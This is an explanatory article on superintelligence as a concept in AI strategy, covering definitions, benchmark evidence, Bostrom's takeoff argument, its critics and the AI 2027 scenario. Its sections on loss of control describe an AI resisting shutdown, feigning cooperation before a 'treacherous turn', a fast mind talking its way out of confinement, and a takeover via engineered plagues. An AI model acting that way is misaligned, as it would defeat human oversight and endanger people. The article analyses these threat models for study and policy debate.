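# Superintelligence as a term and a concept in AI strategy

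## What superintelligence means and how it differs from general AI

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the best human minds in nearly every field. Researchers call a machine with this level of intelligence an artificial superintelligence, or ASI. No ASI existed as of December 2026. The idea is about sixty years old. It began in speculative papers by mathematicians and is now part of arguments about national strategy, company policy and law. People use it to argue that a country should race to build advanced AI, that rivals should deter one another from building it, or that governments should prohibit it. Others argue that the concept is a poor guide to policy.

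Superintelligence can be confused with two related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its level of intelligence. Authors use all three terms loosely, so two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is near may only be using different definitions.

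### From Good to Bostrom

Later writers start from a definition by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The inference depends on the word "all" because it includes machine design. A machine that surpassed people only at AI engineering might also set off the explosion, but one that surpassed them at everything except engineering would not.

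Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Good also suggested that the machine's value would be one "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, which Good estimated at no less than 100,000 million pounds, but was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

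In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's argument but thought it too optimistic. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind equivalent to a human one that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what.

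The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the current term its standard meaning, though the wording has varied. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. This excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects, and which do much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The best-known version, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). It makes the comparison with "humans" rather than "the best human brains". The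 passage reprinted in *AI as IA* (2025) shows that Bostrom offered this wording tentatively and left open how anyone would build such a mind and whether it would be conscious.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. A copy of a competent engineer's mind running 10,000 times as fast as the original would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes, and the outside world would seem almost frozen to it. Vinge had used a more extreme case to argue that confinement would fail. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers has years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would set it free.

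A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any present system. One example would be a million copies of a human-level AI that each read the evidence on a different candidate drug and share what they learn. Adding minds helps most when a problem can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where adding minds helps little. A person sped up tenfold would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one person would.

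A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, which would probably not arrive at a single human insight even after a thousand years of experience. The gap between a quality superintelligence and people would be roughly like the gap between people and dogs.

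Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in what they can do directly but could eventually achieve the same things, since any one of them could build the other two. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, because an AGI could take on all three forms. This would settle by definition the debate about how quickly one would follow the other. That seems too quick, because a single AGI that runs at human speed, on hardware too expensive to duplicate, is not superintelligent in any of the three senses. How long it stays that way depends on chips and money. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who would keep AGI safe by restricting its hardware, think, however, that a system held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

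### How many domains, by what margin, against whom

Good's "all" is strict, because a machine fails his definition if any person can match it at even one intellectual activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions without saying how many. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates Bostrom's definition with a hypothetical system that beats humans in 17 domains out of 20, and contrasts it with a "savant", a system far ahead in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attempts a measurable definition and requires a lead in every family of tasks tested, which the 17-out-of-20 system would not have. The three missing domains would matter a great deal for strategy, since a machine that was poor at AI research, planning and persuasion would be a very different rival from one that was poor at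 cooking, portraiture and humor.

On the margin, most authors make do with an adverb: "far", "much", "greatly". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal on national security, has "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". The Kardashev-style scale is unusual in giving a number. For each family of tasks it takes the machine's average quality q_A and the average quality q_H of a team of human experts, and divides the difference by its standard error:

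m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here s is the spread of the difference from task to task and n is the number of tasks. A value of m of about 2 or more counts as a superhuman margin. The trouble is that the standard error shrinks as the test grows. Take a machine that leads the experts by 2 percentage points, with a spread of 20 points. On 100 tasks m is 1 and the machine fails; on 400 tasks m is 2 and the same machine passes. The formula can establish that a lead is real. It cannot establish that the lead is great, which is what the adverbs were for. (The scale adds further conditions, sustained self-improvement among them.)

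Definitions of superintelligence differ most in whom they compare the system with. Morris and colleagues' widely used scheme, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises, ranks systems by the share of people they outperform: over half for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso" and everyone for "superhuman". In the version of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system at the top level is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). This scheme compares systems with individuals, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a much more demanding standard. Its ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth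 of the time. Bostrom can be read as comparing machines with either individuals or groups. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) cites passages where he compares them with humanity's combined intellectual capability, but in the growth curve that *Superintelligence 6* describes, a machine matches the whole of civilisation only well after it passes human level.

The difference between outperforming any individual and outperforming people working together matters most for strategy. Governments and large companies are already more capable than any one person, so a machine that outperforms every individual would not necessarily outperform a state. The 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence refers to outperforming "all humans", which could mean each of them or all of them together. Some researchers would stop using humans as the benchmark. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable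 Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new skills. Critics who regard AI as a normal technology doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity.

### AGI, "powerful AI" and transformative AI

Genewein and colleagues set a low bar for AGI on all three points: it must match roughly the median person, on most cognitive tasks, with no margin required. Others set the bar so high that AGI overlaps with superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full AGI" for a system that does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and compares it to the ten most competent people the reader knows combined into one. *Superintelligence Strategy* abandons the term AGI, since an AI system that cannot fold clothes might not qualify and could still threaten national security. It proposes that governments instead watch three specific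 capabilities: cyberattack, virology and automated AI research. The US government now applies the term "Super Intelligence" to AI of every kind, so official usage does not help separate the two concepts.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to avoid the "sci-fi baggage and hype" of other terms (quoted in Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*). Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. On its own, this is a modest bar, because it covers most fields rather than virtually all, doesn't specify how much smarter the model must be, and compares it with a single outstanding person. But Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's prediction that by about 2027 computing clusters will be able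 to run millions of instances, each at superhuman speed, like a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million laureates. Powerful AI would then be superintelligent in Bostrom's speed and collective senses, even if no single instance were much smarter than a laureate.

Transformative AI isn't on these scales because the term refers to an effect, which can arrive without the capability. In an example using figures from Genewein and colleagues, a piece of AI work needs $1 billion of computing today, and better chips and algorithms cut the cost fourfold each year while the AI gets no smarter. The same work would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years, $15,000 after eight and a little under $1,000 after ten, when a village school could afford it. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect "Cognitive Industrialization" and consider some degree of it highly plausible even if the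 best models stop improving. Jobs, education and politics could change as much as they did with mechanical industry, without any AI more intelligent than that of 2026.

Conversely, a superintelligence could exist and leave the world much as it was. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that meets the strictest definition of ASI, but a regulator forbids its use outside the building, or each answer costs more than anyone will pay. The definition allows this, though how long it could last is a separate question.

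### Testing the systems of December 2026

AI has now produced results in mathematics and neighbouring fields that whole professions had not managed. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a certain kind of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with its size. They also list a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI has also helped to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, and the proof has passed a computer check. Mathematicians had worked on the original form of that hypothesis for more than 160 years. On that problem, AI has arguably surpassed even the standard of an expert community working for a decade, though far fewer than tens of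 thousands of people ever worked on it full time.

Evidence on the other side comes from questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 of them, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools, and the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, sixteen correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-answer measure, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning time did little to reduce these errors. It raised the score of Google's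 Gemini 4 Carbon by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

Human volunteers with pen and paper, tested on one question from each group, were right 90.8% of the time. The best models did better on a single try, so the exam doesn't show that models fall below an ordinary person. Nobody measured the volunteers' consistency, but someone who is right on 90.8% of questions, never changes an answer on repetition, and errs independently from one variant to the next would get every variant right in roughly 68% of the groups (0.908 to the fourth power). Real errors probably cluster in the harder groups, which would raise that figure. The exam is evidence against the claim that current AI "greatly" exceeds humans, because in seeing and counting it has no large lead over people not chosen for any special talent. The volunteers did best on visual questions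 and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones, while the models did the reverse.

Neither kind of evidence is a representative sample. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if some earlier model had failed it, and the public hears about famous proofs because the AI succeeded. Neither shows average performance across "domains of interest", and the verdicts below have to allow for that.

| Definition | Met in December 2026? | Reason |
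|---|---|---|
| "Savant": far ahead in one or a few domains | Yes | A pocket calculator already qualifies |
| AGI: the median person on most cognitive tasks | No clear answer | The best models beat individual volunteers on easy questions, but Genewein and colleagues judge current models not yet general enough, and nobody has an agreed list of tasks |
| Powerful AI: smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | No clear answer | AI has proved open theorems and ported a 500,000-line program in under two weeks; there is no agreed test for biology or writing at that level |
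| Transformative AI | No | Cheap cognitive work on an industrial scale is still a forecast |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | One exception is enough, and counting objects is one |
| Bostrom's superintelligence (2014) | Almost certainly not | "Virtually all" forgives one weak domain, but the weaknesses include vision, spatial reasoning and probably memory |
| ASI: beats large groups of experts at virtually everything | No | AI has reached this standard on single problems only |

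The entry on memory is based on weaker evidence than the other entries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a ten-domain test on which models did well in mathematics and general knowledge but poorly in long-term memory storage. That was in February, and models have changed since.

### The four claims that connect the concept to decisions

An argument about what a government or company should do now about superintelligence needs further claims beyond the definition, usually these four.

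1. It may come soon. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, and was wrong. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Bostrom in 1998 made a case for the first third of this century, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one to two years away. Those forecasts are still open.

2. It may come fast. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it could be short if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues note that such a loop could in principle make the growth rate itself keep rising. In finite systems, they add, friction normally bends such curves flat, and nobody knows where that would happen here.

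3. It would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critical reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, lists this as the first proposition: a system with enough intelligence relative to the others will determine the fate of the world. A holder who used the lead to end all competition would become a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

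4. Either people or the AI itself would hold that advantage. If Good's condition of docility is satisfied, it belongs to whoever controls the machine, be it a state, a company or a handful of individuals. If not, the outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI whose goals differ from theirs.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the advice changes accordingly. Someone who accepts the first but doubts the second should expect to have time to watch and adjust. Someone who accepts the first two but doubts the third should expect a very disruptive industry, but not a contest for control of the world. The fourth claim matters most in choosing between racing and restraint. Vinge argued in 1993 that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first, but that is a reason to hurry only if the winner stays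 in charge of what it has built. The claims are also less likely to be true together than individually. A person who gives each of the first three an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together a one in eight chance. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how bad the outcome would be and on the downsides of acting.

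## Bostrom's 2014 argument from a fast takeoff to control of the world

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these four claims into one argument. Bostrom argued that once a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence, it will probably go far beyond that level within a few years, and perhaps within days. The first project to get there could then be far enough ahead of its rivals to take control of the world. Control might pass to the machine itself, because a very intelligent system need not have goals that people would like. Bostrom therefore wanted researchers to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one, and rival projects to collaborate so that none skimped on safety to win a race.

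### The takeoff formula

Bostrom separates the takeoff from the work of building a machine of roughly human intelligence in the first place. That work could take another century and the takeoff a weekend. For the speed of the takeoff he gives a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom calls the formula qualitative because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

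Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two phases. At first, people do most of the work, and a promising system attracts more money, researchers and computers. The second phase begins at what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world combined. From then on, every gain in the system's intelligence also increases the effort applied to its next improvement.

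Bostrom is less sure about recalcitrance, but gives reasons why it might fall near human level. If the algorithms lack only one key insight, finding it could take a system from below human level to far above it. People may also misjudge how far apart levels of intelligence are. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so a machine that improves steadily would seem to cross it in a jump. A system that had just learned to read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress in weeks. More computers would also allow more copies, and a program that runs on one PC could grow a thousandfold for about a million dollars.

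Language models have weakened the reading example. They were trained on much of the public internet long before they matched people at most tasks, so they had already used up that source of easy gains. A system that needs enormous data centres from the start is also unlikely to expand cheaply. Bostrom allowed for this, writing that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers. Partly for that reason, he did not exclude a slow takeoff.

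How recalcitrance changes makes a great difference to the result. Suppose the AI does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and growth is only a straight line. Bostrom's best-known example has recalcitrance falling as 1/I. Before the crossover, people apply a constant effort c and the system doubles in capability every 18 months. At the crossover the AI adds as much effort as the people do, and from there:

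dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. About 15.5 months after the crossover, the system is ten times as capable as it was then, and just before month 18, when the equation gives an infinite value, it is a thousand times as capable. Physical limits would take effect before that, and Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration. Later models, including the one behind the AI 2027 scenario, try to estimate the quantities he assumed.

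Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries and leaves time to build new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years, during which he imagines laid-off workers demanding a guaranteed income while small groups manoeuvre for power. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days (the next chapter extends this to weeks), so only earlier preparations would matter. Bostrom concedes that history contains no precedent for a fast or moderate takeoff, but still thinks either is more likely than a slow one.

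### Why the lead has to be long compared with the takeoff

Whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long its lead is compared with the takeoff. Bostrom looked for evidence on typical leads in six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
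| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb fits the Soviet two-stage weapon of November 1955 better than the 1953 device.) All six gaps are longer than a one-week takeoff and shorter than a twenty-year one. With a one-year takeoff, three of the leaders would have finished before their rival began, but the other three had leads of four months or less.

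In this example, an AI project is six months ahead of a follower, which goes through the same stages six months later without copying the leader or suffering sabotage. A takeoff is complete when the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the start. The leader's margin at that point also depends on the shape of the growth, so the table compares steady exponential growth with Bostrom's accelerating curve, stretched or squeezed to fit each takeoff length.

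| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's margin, steady growth | Leader's margin, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Still 25 weeks from starting | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| One year | Halfway through | About 32 times | About 415 times |
| Twenty years | Six months from the end | About 1.2 times | About 18 times |

In the one-week case the leader has no competition. Bostrom works through a version of the one-year case himself, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence while the follower is still three months short of the crossover, and Bostrom thinks this lead would be decisive. He compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens when the first goes over the top and starts down the other side.

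Over twenty years of steady growth, a six-month lead gives a margin of about 20%, which is ordinary in commercial competition. If growth accelerates towards the end, however, the same lead gives an 18-fold margin. The lead should therefore be compared with the final, fastest stretch of the takeoff rather than its total length. The follower still reaches the same point six months later, so the advantage is decisive only if the leader can use those months to stop it, for example by disabling its computers.

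In practice, a project's lead can shrink or grow. Spies, published papers and departing employees help followers catch up. A leader can protect its lead by withholding its findings, as British intelligence did when its cryptographers found the main ideas of public-key encryption years before academics did. Bostrom adds that a project staffed by copies of an AI would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. He also expects governments to seize any project on their territory that seems close to takeoff, so a company that was ahead might not benefit from its lead.

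### When a leader would form a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of the world under it. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of reliably enforced global norms.

A leader with a decisive advantage may decline to use it to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom's example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated using or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the great powers would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan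 because he expected to be outvoted.

It is doubtful that the US nuclear monopoly was decisive. In the reading-group discussion hosted by Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have struggled to do so.

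Bostrom thinks human leaders hold back from seizing power for reasons that may not apply to an AI. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. Moral rules, the difficulty of acting together and uncertainty about the results of seizing power also restrain people. An AI might value each additional resource as much as the last, follow no such moral rules and see the consequences more clearly. On this argument, a singleton is most likely when the AI itself holds the advantage.

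### Why the AI might hold the advantage

Bostrom's case for loss of control starts from two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a system could be brilliant at planning and have making paperclips as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. The paperclip maker can make more paperclips if it has more energy and materials, if nobody changes its goal, and if nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death or hate people.

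An AI that understood this while it was still weak would have a reason to cooperate, since its makers would correct it if it openly resisted. It could turn on them once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The possibility undermines the obvious safety test of watching whether the system behaves well. Combined with a decisive advantage, the two theses lead to his worst case, in which a single agent with the wrong goal controls everything and no one can correct it.

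The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the argument also needs the claim that their methods will often produce an unintended goal without their noticing. Instrumental convergence also applies more strongly to some goals than others. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more resources, whereas one whose goal is to finish a translation by noon has much less use for them. Even an AI with open-ended goals would have to weigh the gain from seizing power against the risk of failure, which a decisive advantage makes small.

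Bostrom's argument requires an AI that can defeat whatever opposition it actually meets, not one with unlimited intelligence. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributed to him the view that a superintelligence would achieve "virtual omnipotence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom does not claim this.

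### Hanson's objection that growth would be spread across the economy

The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, replied to the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepts that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people and may greatly speed up economic growth. He doubts that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go from weaker than a single person to stronger than everyone else combined within weeks. To do that, it would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can.

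Hanson treats intelligence as an average over many mental tasks, each of which depends on many specialised parts, or "modules". A system that innovates well in many areas needs thousands of good modules, and no single improvement would make them all better. Innovators usually sell access to their improvements, so their rivals benefit too. A project that kept its improvements secret would give up the income it needed to grow. Hanson compares Bostrom's picture to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an "industry" and waving it about in the town square.

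In the reading-group discussion, the researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. He also thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's. Grace noted that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from outside it, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar speed.

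The best reply to Hanson is that AI research may be the one task whose improvement speeds up all the others. The IAPS policy paper *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could widen quickly once one group automates AI research. A quickly widening lead would defeat Hanson's objection if the group kept its automated researchers to itself and they were much better than what everyone else could buy. Neither condition follows from Bostrom's formula, which describes a single system without rivals. Miles Brundage, in a review of Bostrom's book, judged that it "hardly settles the issue".

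The objection is weaker for a larger project, which would start with a larger share of the world's talent and computers and so could more plausibly become dominant. But such a project would already have bought most of the chips it could get, so it would have less room to expand suddenly, which makes a very fast takeoff less plausible.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Hanson accepts rapid growth but denies that one project would capture it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI could sustain accelerating growth through several orders of magnitude.

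The first objection is that such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often flattens out. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, gave an infinite number of people by 2026. Second, good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Third, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a task becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow, the task gets only ten times faster. Fourth, chips run into limits of energy, money and physics. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains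 in performance.

Thorstad then turns to Bostrom's 18-month doubling, which Bostrom had called roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. Bostrom can infer that recalcitrance fell as 1/I only if people applied constant effort. But the effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

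That conclusion depends on the unit of intelligence, which Bostrom left open. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies hardware capacity by about three million. If intelligence is proportional to hardware, eighteen times the effort produced three million times the yearly gain, so the effort per unit of gain fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's equation would still produce an explosion, though a slightly slower one. If intelligence instead rises by one step with each doubling of hardware, each step took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, and the equation no longer produces an explosion. The eighteenfold increase therefore refutes Bostrom's argument only when combined with the fifth reason, that intelligence grows slowly relative to computing.

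The evidence for the fifth reason is mixed. Chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Weather forecasting is better evidence for Thorstad, since its linear gains don't come from a logarithmic scale. The takeoff formula depends on a measure of the ability to do AI research, and nobody has shown which kind of measure matters there.

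Tests of self-improvement so far give reason for caution about a fast takeoff. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that the gains from most autonomous self-improvement loops soon level off, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. They looked mainly at systems that revise their own prompts, code or weights, a narrower process than a laboratory using AI throughout its research.

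### Sotala's argument that a fast takeoff is unnecessary

Even if Thorstad is right about growth, an AI might not need much of it to gain a decisive advantage. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) argues that a fast takeoff is sufficient for such an advantage but not necessary. The AI only needs some offensive ability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it. In Sotala's example, an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics releases plagues, then rebuilds with drone factories that it bought legally. It need not be better than people at anything else. Attackers often have the easier task because a defender has to stop every attack.

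How capable an AI must be to take over depends on its goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could accept the destruction of civilisation. One whose goal is for living people to be happy would need a gentler and more difficult way to take over. Either would have to keep running afterwards, so an AI that relied on power stations run by people could not kill the staff. This dependence protects people less as the economy becomes more automated. Even before then, an AI that expected to be shut down might attack without being sure it could rebuild.

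Participants in the reading group disagreed about the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as a possible precedent. A few hundred men overthrew two empires, but disease and many local allies helped them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that an AI could have allies too, for example by advising one side in a world war. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he also argued from historical cases that gradual growth could let one project dominate, but he later added a note that the argument contained "a big mistake".

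If Sotala is right, a government that watches only for a sudden jump in general intelligence could miss the danger, and should also track particular abilities such as the design of pathogens. But the argument depends on attack staying ahead of defence. In a slow takeoff, defenders would also have AI systems, and years to stockpile vaccines and secure their networks. Even a plague that killed most people wouldn't give an AI control of the world if other AI systems survived to contest it. It is also uncertain whether any such advantage could overcome nuclear deterrence.

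Thorstad welcomes arguments for catastrophe that don't rely on explosive growth, but thinks their proponents must defend claims that Bostrom's version doesn't need. They must explain how one AI would prevail when rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. They must also show that ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion could permanently disempower humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably would not. If the danger is decades away, they must also explain why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to successors who will know more about the systems involved.

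## The AI 2027 scenario and the speed of an intelligence explosion

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional history of the near future in which an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by December 2027. Bostrom had described this kind of takeoff without giving dates. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. By early 2026, AI lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. During 2027, the company goes from AI that can replace its programmers to AI that far exceeds people at everything. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on with AI whose goals it has failed to control, and the AI takes over. In the other, the company slows down to build a system it can control, and the small group of people in charge gains the advantage.

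Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the scenario as a forecast, not as advice. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because progress could stall for decades, whereas AGI cannot arrive in the past. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the first of the milestones below, which the scenario places in March 2027.

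### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the takeoff into four milestones. Each has a multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI of that level than it would with humans working alone. The forecast holds the computing power for training fixed, so all progress must come from better software.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date in the scenario | Time to the next milestone for people without AI |
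|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, on the same terms | 25 | August 2027 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
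| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | December 2027 | |

Unlike most definitions of superintelligence, this one quantifies "vastly". The AI must be twice as far above the best human professional as that person is above the median professional, on a scale where each doubling of skill counts as one step.

The multipliers are much smaller than the AI's advantage at individual tasks. With 5% of its computers, the company can run 30 superhuman coding agents for every human researcher, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding then goes about 100 times faster but research as a whole goes only five times faster, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next.

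The AI 2027 takeoff forecast calculates dates by dividing the human working time by the multiplier, which rises from one milestone to the next. The middle estimates add up to 118 years of human work. If the multiplier climbs smoothly, the first 4 years of work take about five months, the next 19 take less than four months, and the last 95 take about two months, for a total of a little over ten months. The scenario takes nine months, and the median of the forecast's simulation is about a year.

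AI therefore finishes the longest stretch of human work fastest, and the forecast depends on very large multipliers that nobody can check against experience. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the remaining 114 years of work would take four and a half years instead of less than six months. The human working times are also guesses. For the 95 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years. Their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

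### How the authors have revised their dates

The authors first moved their dates later, then earlier again. Lifland made the first change within weeks, moving the forecast back noticeably but not greatly after criticism of the model behind AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. A larger change came in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point.

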